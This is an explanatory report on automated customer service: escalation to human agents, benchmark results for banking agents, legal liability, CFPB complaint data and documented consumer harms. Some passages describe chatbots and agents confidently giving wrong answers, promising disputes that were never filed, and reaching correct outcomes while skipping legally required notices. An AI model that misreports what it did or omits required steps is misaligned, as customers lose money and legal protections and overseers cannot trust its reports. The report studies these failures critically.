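# Automated customer service: reaching a human, liability for wrong answers, and the evidence of harm to consumers

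## How automated customer service works and how a case reaches a human

Automated customer service uses software instead of a person to answer a company's customers by text or voice. The software, called an automated agent, may follow a script or use a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write fluent replies. A human agent is a person who serves customers for the company, as an employee or contractor. Escalation is the transfer of a customer's case from an automated agent to a human agent. Most legal and practical problems with the technology start when escalation fails to happen or when a customer acts on a wrong answer from the software.

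Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the first documented chatbot, ELIZA, at MIT in 1966, and it often got caught in loops of dialogue, according to *AB 1609* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on customer service chatbots. Companies put recorded menus in front of their call centres to route callers and save money, and later added chat windows to their websites and apps. By 2023 the ten largest American commercial banks all had chatbots, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal agency that collects complaints about financial companies.

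It is hard to say how many companies use automated agents today. The California committee repeats an estimate that 80 percent of companies used or planned to adopt service chatbots in 2025, but the number comes from a chatbot vendor's blog. Official statistics are more reliable, but they cover AI use in general and don't isolate customer service. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent if each firm counts in proportion to its employees. In the European Union, 20 percent of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.48 percent the year before, according to Eurostat figures reported by Cyprus Mail (2025). The employee-weighted American figure is probably closer to what customers encounter, since large companies have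 most of the customers. Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) found that service chatbots are the form of AI Americans encounter most often in finance, and that more Americans felt negative than positive about them.

### One disputed charge, three systems

Suppose a customer's bank statement shows a debit card payment she did not make. She wants the bank to open a dispute and return the money.

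The oldest kind of system is a scripted menu. The customer presses buttons or phone keys to move down a decision tree, from cards to recent payments to a short list of problems. A slightly more flexible version scans her typed words for keywords and returns a stored reply. Somebody at the bank wrote every reply in advance, so these systems cannot invent a policy, but they are bad at recognising requests. If she types "I never bought this" and the rule looks for the word "dispute", she may only get back the details of the payment she is contesting. The CFPB described this failure in 2023, saying that only certain words or phrasings may start the dispute process and that people with limited English fare worst.

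Even a caller who finds the right branch can end up with the wrong team, because a stolen card, a payment she was tricked into making and a dispute with a shop can look much alike at first. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated agent that the British bank NatWest built on other companies' language models to sort such cases. It asks follow-up questions and then labels the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. The researchers tested it on about 3,000 simulated customers modelled on real call transcripts, and the best model improved classification accuracy by 30.6 percent over the bank's older phone menu. They don't report absolute accuracy, so it is unknown how many customers still reach the wrong team.

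In a second design, a language model answers from the company's documents. The software searches the bank's policies for passages that seem to fit her message, and the model writes a reply from them. She can describe the problem in her own words, but each reply is new text, and nobody at the bank reads it before she does. The search may return the rule for credit cards when she holds a debit card, or the model may misstate a correct passage. She might then read that the deadline for disputes has passed when it has not, in a reply worded as confidently as a correct one. If she believes it, she closes the chat and the bank never learns of the mistake.

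In the newest systems, the bank also connects the model to tools, which are functions that look up a payment, block a card, file a dispute or issue a refund. A mistake can then change her account as well as give her a wrong answer. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests such systems at an invented bank with 698 policy documents and 97 tasks. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead. The best model completed 25.5 percent of the tasks. When the researchers gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score was still only 39.7 percent, so poor search explains only part of the failure. The models also misapplied rules they had been given. Models have improved quickly since then. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which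 ranks current models on tasks from the same framework, the leader stood at 51.3 percent at the start of December 2026. The tasks are deliberately hard, needing more than nine tool calls on average, and a model would do better on a question about opening hours.

An agent may also reach the right result in the wrong way. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a bank that wants written confirmation of a debit card dispute reported orally must tell the customer so at the time and give her the address to send it to. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that file an identical dispute. One leaves out this notice, but the bank's records look the same in both cases. Across seven models and 120 tasks in six regulated fields, 69.3 percent of runs reached the correct result, but only 13.8 percent also followed the required process. In banking, the figures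 were 94.3 percent and 5.7 percent.

These numbers should be read with caution because the customers were simulated, the seven models did not include the newest, and another language model did much of the grading. That model agreed with a human expert on 88 percent of the runs that the team used to tune it. Yu and colleagues also say that failing their checklist does not establish illegality. Still, a bank that checks only whether its agent filed the dispute would miss nearly all of these lapses. The test's default safeguard, under which the agent drafts the dispute and separate software submits it once the customer confirms the details, would not catch them either. It blocks a filing that the customer did not approve but does not detect that she never received a notice.

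All three designs can also fail to transfer the customer to a person. The menu has no option for an operator, the model rewords the same answer, or the filing tool returns an error and the agent tries again. Regulators use the term "doom loop" for repeated unhelpful replies with no way to reach a person.

### When the case moves to a person

A company decides in advance what should trigger an escalation, and the simplest trigger is a customer asking for a person. Designers distinguish a hard escalation, in which the system routes the customer to a human agent because they asked, from a soft one, in which it offers to connect them. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live trial with about 2,700 users in which a redesigned assistant cut hard escalations from 5.6 to 3.1 percent of its replies and soft ones from 9.6 to 2.5 percent. The rate at which cases went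 to human agents barely changed, from 8.6 to 8.2 percent, which suggests that how often an assistant mentions a human agent is a poor guide to how many people reach one.

Low confidence can trigger a transfer to a human without the customer noticing. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed technical standard, has the agent declare that it is abstaining and give the reason when it has too little evidence, finds two policies in conflict or reaches the limit of its authority. The system then opens the case to a suitable person. The agent can instead ask a human colleague a single question in the middle of a task, such as whether the customer meant to cancel one order or both, and then carry on.

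Some subjects should go to a person however confident the software is. NatWest's system moves customers out of the automated chat when they show signs of vulnerability or want to stop, and can direct them to a specialist phone line. In tests, more than 90 percent of the transfers it made were warranted, and it made more than 90 percent of those it should have. But the tests relied on set trigger phrases, which a frightened customer may not use. Melody Morehouse, who works for a compliance software vendor, argues in Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* for guaranteed human handling of fraud claims and security events, which would send the disputed charge to a person at the first message. She also argues that after one or two failed attempts, customers should get an option to reach a person that they can't miss.

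Repeated failure is the trigger for handing a case to a human that has the best evidence behind it, and according to that evidence, companies tend to act on it too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Workers supervised an automated agent that handled standard cases, and the paper compares 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that people handled alone.

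| How the chat reached a person | Share of chats | Length, against human-only chats | Customer rating (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No significant change |
| Algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower |

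When the algorithm waited for signs of anger, customers were also 6 percentage points more likely to come back about the same problem within seven days. These transfers came late in the conversation, and the workers who received them sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the workers thought the case was beyond saving. Matching cannot rule out that the customers who got angry had harder problems to begin with. Even then, the practical advice would hardly change, because the system can count failed attempts several messages before the customer shows anger.

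An agent can also escalate too readily, which costs the company money and makes the customer queue unnecessarily. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes a scenario in which the agent already has the answer to the customer's follow-up question and should give it and close the case. Three of 20 models did so, and the other 17 passed the customer to a manager.

The information passed to the human agent matters as much as the timing of the transfer. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) gives the usual advice: the human agent should receive a readable summary of the conversation, the customer's details and every action the software has tried, and the customer should be told that a transfer is under way and why. In a sample conversation from *AgentChangeBench* (2025), much of this information is missing. The software tries to dispute a payment of $149.99, gets an error suggesting that a dispute may already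 exist, and transfers the customer with a note that she needs help filing a dispute. The note mentions an error without describing it and omits the amount and the transaction number, so the human agent has to establish all of that again. The human agent also needs the authority to resolve the case. One who can read the file but cannot open a dispute or return the money will have to pass the customer on again. In Alibaba's experiment, the worker who took over a chat was responsible for completing it.

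### What companies count, and what it costs

Managers track two measures that can conflict. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved. The resolution rate is the share in which the customer's problem was solved. A customer who gives up before reaching a human raises the containment rate and lowers the resolution rate. The two measures can also agree. On Taobao, chats that never escalated to a human led to repeat contact about as often as comparable human-only chats, although customers liked them much less. But Alibaba, Taobao's owner, had reserved its automated agent for standard problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats.

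Companies that want to cut costs are tempted to measure containment, because the system logs it at the end of each contact and every contained contact is one that no human agent had to take. Measuring resolution requires follow-up, and the customer bears most of the burden of an unsolved problem, or its cost appears weeks later in another department's budget. Entrepreneur argues that companies that measure success by deflecting customers end up trapping them in loops.

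Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises companies on technology, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and 91 percent reported pressure from senior executives to adopt AI. By the following spring, their spending on AI had risen 38 percent while their total budgets had grown 2 percent (Gartner, 2026), so much of the extra money has to come from the rest of the department's budget, including wages. About 31 percent had already laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to do so by early 2027 (Gartner, 2026).

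It is unclear whether automation saves as much as executives hope. In 2023 the CFPB cited an estimate of about $0.70 saved per interaction, but that figure mostly reflects simpler chatbots. CIO's *AI in customer service* (2026) reports a Gartner forecast that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each problem it solves. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one is per interaction and the other per solved problem, and neither gives the cost of a contact with a human agent. Customers' use of company chatbots has not changed measurably since 2022, according to Gartner (2026), and 87 percent of customers in another Gartner survey (2026) want companies that use generative AI in customer service to keep a human option.

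### Where a complaint goes

If the bank refuses the dispute or never registers it, the customer normally makes a formal complaint to the bank next. In the United States, she can then complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the bank for a response but does not rule on who is right. State and city consumer agencies also take complaints. In the United Kingdom, she can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides individual cases and can order the bank to pay. A regulator that receives the same complaint many times may investigate the underlying practice, regardless of how the individual cases ended.

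In the United States, such action usually rests on a claim that the practice is unfair or deceptive. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. States have their own versions of these laws, and California's covers "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business acts. Neither federal test requires intent to harm or mislead, so a bank whose chatbot gives customers a false deadline for disputes risks a charge of deception even if nobody at the bank knew about the error. A chat that offers no way to reach a human, and so leaves people paying fees they could not contest, fits better under unfairness.

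## What complaint records can and cannot show

The CFPB's Consumer Complaint Database, the obvious place to look for harm from automated agents in American finance, is a poor measure of how often chatbots fail. The CFPB collects complaints mainly to get people an answer from the company. The database also leaves out airlines, shops and most other businesses that use automated agents.

### How a complaint becomes a record

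Suppose the earlier customer, who did not recognise a debit card payment, cannot resolve the problem through her bank's chatbot and complains to the CFPB. On the form she picks a product, the issue that best describes her problem and usually a more specific sub-issue. She then writes her own account of what happened, called the complaint narrative. The bank has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it asks for more time.

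No option on the CFPB's complaint form identifies an automated agent. In the CFPB's *Consumer complaint form product and issue options* (2023), the nearest entries are "Problem with customer service" for credit cards and student loans, "Can't contact lender or servicer" for payday loans, and several mortgage entries that begin "Trying to communicate with the company". All of these would also cover a slow human agent or an unanswered letter. Checking accounts have no similar options. A customer who had trouble with her bank's automated agent after her card was stolen would probably choose "Transaction was not authorized", and her complaint would look like any other about a stolen card. The CFPB's *Field reference*, which describes each column of the database, lists a column for how the complaint reached the CFPB but none for how the customer had tried to reach the bank.

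A complaint record therefore shows that a chatbot was involved only if the consumer's narrative mentions it. For this reason, researchers have had to search narratives for words such as "chatbot", and the CFPB turned to individual complaints for its 2023 report on chatbots, which Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023) covered. The CFPB has published narratives only for complaints received since March 2015, and only if the consumer agreed. According to Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*, a vendor's newsletter for lenders, 3,840,115 of the 17.2 million complaints in the database in August 2026 had a published narrative, or about 22 percent. A word search could not reach the rest.

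The CFPB sends complaints about banks with less than $10 billion in assets to other regulators and does not publish them in its public database, according to its *Consumer Complaint Database* page. Even years of complaints about a small bank's chatbot would therefore not appear there.

### Where the errors come from

To file a complaint, a customer has to know that the CFPB exists, find the form and explain her problem again, when dealing with an automated agent has already worn her out. Many people who give up at the chatbot presumably never file. A customer who believes a wrong answer won't file either, so the most convincing errors are among the least likely to appear in the data.

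Willingness to file also varies widely from place to place. Georgia has about 17 times Vermont's population but produced about 370 times as many complaints in 2025 (517,731 against 1,393), according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Worse treatment by financial companies is unlikely to explain a rate per person more than 20 times as high. Nearly nine in ten of Georgia's complaints concerned credit reports, which suggests that something specific to credit reporting is causing the difference.

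Other customers file without knowing that they dealt with software. A language model writes well enough to pass for a person, so a complaint about one may describe an unhelpful human representative. Customers can also mistake a human agent who pastes in stock replies for a bot.

Keyword searches add their own errors. A search for "chatbot" misses customers who wrote "virtual assistant" or "robot", or only that they kept getting the same reply. It also picks up people who mention a chatbot in passing or say they used one to draft the complaint. Researchers can estimate the number of false matches by reading a sample of the results. The number of missed complaints is much harder to estimate because complaints about chatbots are rare. If one complaint in 4,000 concerned a chatbot, a researcher who read 1,000 at random would probably find none.

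Even a perfect count of chatbot complaints would not give a complaint rate without the number of contacts automated agents handled, and no public source counts them all. The CFPB advises readers to consider a company's size and market share, but neither shows how many contacts were automated. A bank that moves half its calls to a voice bot will get more complaints about the bot even if the bot fails less often than the human agents did.

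The CFPB does not verify consumers' narratives, and companies often contest them, so a complaint does not establish that its account is true. In 2025 companies closed 53 percent of all complaints, and 83 percent of those about checking and savings accounts, with an explanation and no relief. An explanation can mean that the customer was mistaken or that the company would not admit an error, and outsiders cannot tell which from the closure category. In April 2017 the CFPB stopped letting consumers record that they disputed a company's response, according to its *Release notes* for the database. Consumers and companies also disagree about whether the consumer had contacted the company before going to the CFPB.

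### Why complaints doubled in a year

The CFPB received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. Credit reporting accounted for 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, or 88 percent. These mostly concern the credit bureaus, the companies that compile records of people's debts and payments. Checking and savings accounts, the category that would include the disputed debit card payment, drew about 104,000 complaints, or 1.6 percent.

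The CFPB attributes much of the rise to credit repair firms, which charge people to get damaging entries removed from their credit reports and use the complaint form to do it. It also lists social media influencers who tell followers to complain, businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores, and AI tools that act for an individual. The concentration in one product supports this account, because a general decline in customer service or a widespread habit of writing with AI should have shown up more evenly across products.

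But complaints about everything else grew too, from roughly 200,000 in 2019 to roughly 829,000 in 2025. Credit repair does not easily explain that fourfold rise, although nearly half of the 829,000 complaints are about debt collection, and some of those may also come from credit repair campaigns.

Evidence of deliberate abuse is weaker than the CFPB's language suggests. In its annual report, the CFPB wrote that language models and AI agents "empower bad actors to flood the system", but its totals already exclude the duplicates it identified. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints on suspicion of fraud, and a single credit bureau made more than 90 percent of those returns. That bureau probably applied the label more freely than its competitors, though fraudsters may instead have strongly preferred it. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, objected in *New Actions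 Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the CFPB had offered no evidence of widespread abuse.

*Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) gave a more favorable account of AI, reporting that ordinary people using it, not bad actors, had driven the surge in complaints. It attributed this finding to the researcher Chris Schmitz. The research appears to be Schmitz, Hammond and Chan's *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), which examines surges in requests to public bodies when AI makes requests easier to make. Its evidence includes 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blamed a surge on AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. These cases can show that many officials see the same pattern, but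 they can't distinguish a customer who asks ChatGPT for help from a credit repair firm that uses it for a thousand clients, so they don't support Chen's confident claim about who filed the complaints.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of how much complaint text language models wrote or substantially changed. It applies a statistical method for estimating that share across a large body of text to 687,241 complaints to the CFPB. For complaints from before ChatGPT's release, the method falsely attributed about 1.5 percent of the text to language models. The estimate reached 15.3 percent by August 2023 but only 17.7 percent a year later.

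These figures give a rough upper limit on how much of the increase in complaints AI could have caused. If 17.7 percent of all complaints in 2024 were AI-assisted, and nobody would have filed them without AI, then AI added about 564,000 complaints, a little more than a third of the increase of 1.53 million over 2023. The true contribution was probably smaller because many of these people would have complained anyway, though the method may miss text written by newer models. The data also end before the jump in 2025.

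Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI-assisted text in areas with fewer university graduates (19.9 against 17.4 percent) and suggest that the tools may help people less used to formal writing. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites experimental work by Sang and Bae in which AI-assisted complaints were more likely to win relief. But a credit repair firm with many clients in those areas would produce the same geographical pattern.

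Complaints may also rise simply because people learn from AI where to complain. Berlin's data protection authority received about 50 percent more complaints in 2025, and its head, Meike Kamp, named this as a main reason in heise's *Berlin Data Protection Authority*.

Companies may also have behaved worse. EconoTimes' *Democratic Senators Seek CFPB Revival After Complaint Surge* (2026) reports a Guardian analysis that found complaints had risen against firms whose enforcement cases the CFPB abandoned. That would fit with firms behaving worse when regulators aren't watching, but complaints doubled overall that year, so a rise at any particular firm proves little without a comparison group.

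Figures on relief are also hard to interpret. The three large credit bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected record, in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. Since complaints about credit reporting roughly doubled, the share that ended in relief seems to have fallen. An increase in unfounded complaints could explain the drop, but so could companies granting relief less readily. The CFPB also found that companies had been using different definitions of relief.

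### Counts and rates: a worked example

Suppose that a researcher searches for "chatbot" in both years. The mention counts below are invented, and the totals are the CFPB's, rounded.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that mention a chatbot | 1,000 | 1,500 | up 50% |
| All complaints | 3.2 million | 6.6 million | up 106% |
| Mentions per 100,000 complaints | 31 | 23 | down 27% |

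A campaigner could report that chatbot complaints had risen by half, and a bank could reply, just as accurately, that they had fallen by more than a quarter as a share of all complaints.

The rate falls here because millions of people complained about their credit reports, which has no bearing on how well a bank's chatbot works. If all 1,500 mentions came from the roughly 829,000 complaints about other products, the 2025 rate would be 181 per 100,000 instead of 23. Dividing by complaints with a published narrative, the only ones the search can reach, would give a third rate. A researcher who picks the denominator after seeing the results can therefore change the trend substantially.

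The count is also a poor measure of harm, because it depends on how many harmed people file. Suppose one in 50 people harmed by a chatbot complained in 2024, and one in 25 did in 2025 because complaints had become easier to draft. The 1,000 complaints in 2024 would then represent 50,000 harmed people, and the 1,500 in 2025 would represent only 37,500. Complaints would have risen by half while the number of people harmed fell by a quarter. If more people had instead been discouraged from complaining, the same counts could hide a large increase in harm. The count also leaves out the size of each loss, so a customer who wasted ten minutes and one who lost her rent money each add one to the total.

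### What the CFPB changed in 2026

In 2026 the CFPB changed both who files complaints and what outsiders can see of them. On 4 February it added pages of warnings to the complaint portal, telling people not to complain about a credit bureau before disputing the error with the bureau. Consumers must also attest, before reaching the form, that their information is truthful and that they have already disputed the error, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. The law firm Cooley, in its own copy of that note, reads the new requirements as applying only to complaints about inaccurate credit reports. The National Consumer Law Center says the notices appear before complaints of any kind, including those about mortgages and debt collection. Both may be right, and even a notice about credit reports can put off someone who came to complain about a bank.

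Trade groups had asked for such a notice. Philip Bohi of the American Financial Services Association called it "a great step in the right direction" in National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Experts quoted in the same publication's *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* warned that the CFPB was making complaints harder to file in order to deter legitimate ones.

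In June the CFPB began requiring anyone creating an online account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. It told third parties to disclose their involvement and gave companies a new manual with common definitions for closing complaints. It is also considering letting companies return a complaint when the user appears to be abusing the process. The National Consumer Law Center objected that the CFPB had not explained how it would tell abuse from a legitimate grievance.

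Common definitions will make companies' figures on relief easier to compare, and identity checks may stop some bulk filing. But these changes also mean that complaint totals from before and after them aren't directly comparable. If complaints fall after June 2026, the fall could reflect fewer spurious filings or more discouraged customers, and it won't be possible to tell which from the totals alone. Bracken (2026) reports in *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the CFPB how it maintains and analyses data in the changed system and got no answer. The CFPB's general counsel called the matter a "non-existent issue".

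On 14 August the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complaint narratives, along with the charts and maps based on its complaint database. It said the narratives are unverified and one-sided, come from an unrepresentative group and do not always describe a breach of the law. It argued that publishing them misleads consumers and needlessly damages companies' reputations. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026) adds the industry's objection that people sometimes complained about the wrong company and that politicians treated complaints as proven.

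Scott Pluta answers each of these reasons in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (2026). He points out that companies can publish a response beside each narrative, that the CFPB never claimed to have a representative sample, and that the database was never meant as a list of proven violations. On verification, he writes that no narrative appeared until the company had confirmed that the person was its customer.

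Two of his replies are weaker than they seem. Companies must choose their public response from a preset list, with entries such as "Company believes complaint is the result of an isolated error", so they cannot really tell their side. Confirming that someone is a customer does not confirm her story, and under the CFPB's rules a complaint could also appear after 15 days if the company had not answered, though companies answered 99.6 percent on time in 2025.

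The CFPB's objections apply mostly to using narratives to estimate how common a problem is, and much less to using one to discover that a problem exists. If a narrative describes in detail a chatbot that will not open a fraud dispute, a reporter or a rival bank can test for that problem without a representative sample. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes using the narratives repeatedly as a data reporter at ProPublica. Tal (2026), in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake*, argues that the financial industry has also lost a vital source of business intelligence.

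The CFPB still collects narratives and shares complaint information with other agencies. It is moving the narratives it has already published to an online reading room for freedom of information releases, though Cobalt Intelligence found them still available through the database on 22 August. For new complaints, the public will see only the categories, none of which identifies a chatbot. Adding a box to the form for "I could not get past an automated system" would restore some of the lost information without publishing anyone's allegations.

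### Two British alternatives

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, regularly publishes how many complaints it receives per 100,000 customers of each large phone and broadband provider. A surge of complaints about one company therefore cannot make another look better, unlike the surge in credit reporting complaints in the worked example. But the rates are still per customer rather than per automated contact, and the complaints are still unverified. A provider may do badly on complaint handling because its customers get stuck with a bot or because its telephone queues are long.

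The Financial Ombudsman Service checks complaints against evidence from both sides. It publishes its final decisions without the customer's name, and it publishes how often it finds against each of the larger firms. An upheld complaint about a chatbot is much stronger evidence than a narrative in the American database, because someone independent has examined the chat log and the bank's reply. But the complainants are an even narrower group, since a customer has to persist through the bank's own process, usually for up to eight weeks, before the ombudsman will look at her case.

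## The harms that consumers report

A detailed complaint can show how an automated agent failed and what the customer stood to lose, although complaints cannot show how often such failures happen. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, which the CFPB published in June 2023, is the best starting point because it quotes customers at length and sorts their problems by type.

The CFPB's staff drew on complaints and a review of how banks were using chatbots. They did not explain how they searched the complaints, how many they read or why they picked the eight they quoted. About 98 million people used an American bank's chatbot in 2022, according to an industry estimate in the report, so eight complaints cannot show how common the problems are. Erie Meyer, then a CFPB official, gave an impression rather than a count when she spoke of "a huge number of people begging for help" in Marketplace's *For banking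 customers, AI chatbots may have trust issues* (2023).

The eight complaints date from June 2020 to January 2023, and seven of them predate ChatGPT. They mostly describe menus, keyword systems and broken software. The CFPB also warned about language models, but it based this warning on studies and press tests of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, not on complaints about a bank's own system. The warning was a forecast in 2023, so evidence for it has to come from newer cases.

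### Customers who cannot reach a person

In June 2020 someone complained about a notice from a debt collector for money they said they did not owe. The collector's phone system kept asking for account details and its online chat kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. The system's designers had apparently assumed that everyone who gets in touch is a customer. A human agent would have understood within a minute that people wrongly pursued for a debt are likely to need help but probably don't have an account.

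Two of the other complaints describe software faults. One customer's chat window froze on the typing screen, and the company listed no customer service number. Another customer's banking app kept asking which account the question concerned. A phone number would have helped both customers, even though chatbots with better language skills would not have.

Bilt, a startup whose credit cards let people earn rewards on rent and mortgage payments, is the fullest recent example. In February 2026 it moved its cards to new financial partners, and customers reported that their rent was paid late, was paid twice or never reached the landlord. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the company (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), an AI chatbot appeared to handle the first stage of customer service. In Protect Borrowers' *Following Reports of “Bilt Card 2.0” Meltdown* (2026), Christina, a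 law student in Boston, said that Bilt charged her for the rent immediately but paid her landlord almost a week late. When she asked about it by text, an automated reply cited high demand and directed her to email. Her email received a generic automated answer that did not address the problem.

Another Bilt customer, whose mortgage payment had not arrived, reached a representative only after he threatened legal action. Bilt evidently had people who could look into the problem, but he had to guess how to reach one.

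Customers can rarely avoid this kind of trouble by choosing a better company. The CFPB pointed out that they discover how hard it is to reach a person only when something goes wrong, after they have signed up. They don't choose their mortgage servicer or the credit bureaus at all. This matters legally because an injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid is one element of an unfair practice.

### Wrong and incomplete answers

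Meyer described a complaint from a customer whose bank's chatbot told them a transfer had gone through when it had not, and the bank charged a fee as a result. This is a very clear case of chatbot harm because the customer relied on a false statement and lost money. However, the account is a summary given in an interview, so outsiders cannot check what the chatbot wrote.

The Bilt complaints have a similar weakness. ProPublica's *The Trump Administration’s Plan for Protecting Consumers?* (2026) describes customers' complaints to the CFPB that Bilt's AI support gave information that was "completely wrong". The article does not reproduce the answers, whereas the customer in the Air Canada case had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Bilt conceded that some members had experienced unacceptable "gaps in service", which is not an admission that its chatbot misinformed anyone, and later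 said it had resolved all problems with the new cards. The complaints still show that customers now blame wrong answers on newer AI systems, as the CFPB had predicted.

Incomplete answers are more common than false ones among the CFPB's examples. One customer's app sent them to an FAQ page that did not cover their situation, and the chatbot then repeated the answers from that page.

In a complaint from October 2022, a customer refinancing a mortgage reported that the lender could not obtain their credit report because it appeared to be frozen. The customer's online account and the credit bureau's automated phone line both indicated that it was not frozen. For two weeks, the customer and the lender both tried and failed to reach someone at the bureau who could explain the contradiction. Experian, apparently the bureau in this case, closed the complaint with non-monetary relief and gave no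 public response, according to Inman.

The phone line may have reported the bureau's records correctly, but the customer needed someone to find out why the lender was seeing something else. A system that can only read out the bureau's record cannot do that. With only that record, a modern language model would give the same unhelpful answer in more fluent language. To solve the problem, it would need access to what the lender saw, or a rule that sends such contradictions to a person.

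### Disputes that never get opened

A dispute starts legal deadlines for the company. Under Regulation E, a bank normally has ten business days to investigate a disputed debit, and it must usually credit the money provisionally if it needs longer. A customer whose dispute never enters the bank's system may get neither the investigation nor the credit, even though she believes she has done what was required.

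In a complaint from January 2023, a customer described reporting a problem through a company's chat service. The agent promised to open a dispute and issue a conditional credit within 48 hours. The following Tuesday there was no credit and no dispute on the website. A second agent confirmed that the first had not opened a dispute, then made the same promise but could not give a case number. After another 48 hours, the customer was chatting with a third agent and expected this attempt to fail too.

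The "agents" in this complaint may have been people, although the CFPB presented it as an example of the limits of chatbots. The customer never calls them bots, and the CFPB's discussion covers "highly scripted representatives" as well as software. The complaint is also a poor example of an unrecognised dispute, because the first agent recognised it and then apparently did nothing. The debt collection complaint is a much better example. The person's whole message was that they did not owe the money, and neither the phone system nor the chat could record it.

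The two problems need different remedies. A company can reduce missed disputes by improving how well its software understands customers. To prevent empty promises, it has to check that a dispute has been filed before anyone, human or automated, confirms it to the customer. A case number issued by the filing system would provide this check cheaply, and the customer could quote it later.

### What delay costs

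In July 2022 a credit card customer with a payment due that day asked the company's virtual assistant for help, and it sent them in circles. They expected a late fee and a late payment on their credit record, despite an excellent history. They complained before either had happened, so the complaint is not evidence of an actual loss. In another complaint from that summer, a company acknowledged that a customer's money had arrived but would neither release it nor send it back. The customer suspected fraud and could discuss the problem only with bots.

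The losses at Bilt were better documented and often larger, since a month's rent is many households' biggest bill. One customer had to make a second mortgage payment to avoid a late fee while the first was missing. Another wrote to the CFPB that the company had paid her rent twice in one month, and Bilt said it compensated her in full as soon as it learned of the problem. Wimbish (2026), in The American Prospect, counts hundreds of complaints to the CFPB about the company. According to Warren's letter, such complaints rose 1,300 percent in February.

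Bilt's payment systems or its partners, not its chatbot, lost the customers' rent, and those customers would have been in trouble however the company answered their messages. The chatbot delayed the repair, but it is hard to say by how much, because a company without a chatbot would also have had long queues that month. Bilt had received tens of thousands of messages and, according to Protect Borrowers, told some customers that live support was unavailable because of high volume. A chart in the chief executive's annual letter indicates that by the end of February only about half of customers were getting a reply within the company's target time.

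Warren asked Bilt for monthly figures on how many requests the chatbot resolved, how many it passed to people and how long customers then waited. Those figures would come close to answering the question, especially if they also covered the months before the switch, as she requested.

Reaching an agent did not always help. In late July 2026, nearly 1,900 Bilt customers received mistaken debt collection notices. One of them, Jordan Carey, saw his credit score drop 50 points in a day. ProPublica reports that a Bilt customer service agent blamed the company's former partner, Wells Fargo, and told him to contact that bank. The agent, human or not, could not help him because Bilt had not yet worked out what had gone wrong. After he posted on Reddit, Bilt instead blamed another partner. His score recovered within a few days.

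The CFPB also suggested that automated systems may be less likely than people to waive a fee or negotiate. This is plausible, since a human agent with some discretion can take pity on a customer. But the evidence the CFPB cites is a ProPublica investigation of software that sets rents for landlords, which has little to do with customer service.

### Personal data, language and age

Complaints are a particularly poor guide to data leaks, because a customer whose card number is stolen seldom learns where the thief got it. The CFPB wrote that complaints had raised concerns about data security, but it quoted none on the subject. Its main example is a 2018 attack in Britain, in which hackers inserted malicious code into a chatbot that Inbenta Technologies supplied for Ticketmaster UK's payments page. The code recorded what customers typed. The attack affected 9.4 million people, and the data included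 60,000 sets of payment card details. The attackers used the chatbot to get their code onto the page, not to extract data through conversation, and they could have used other outside software running there just as well.

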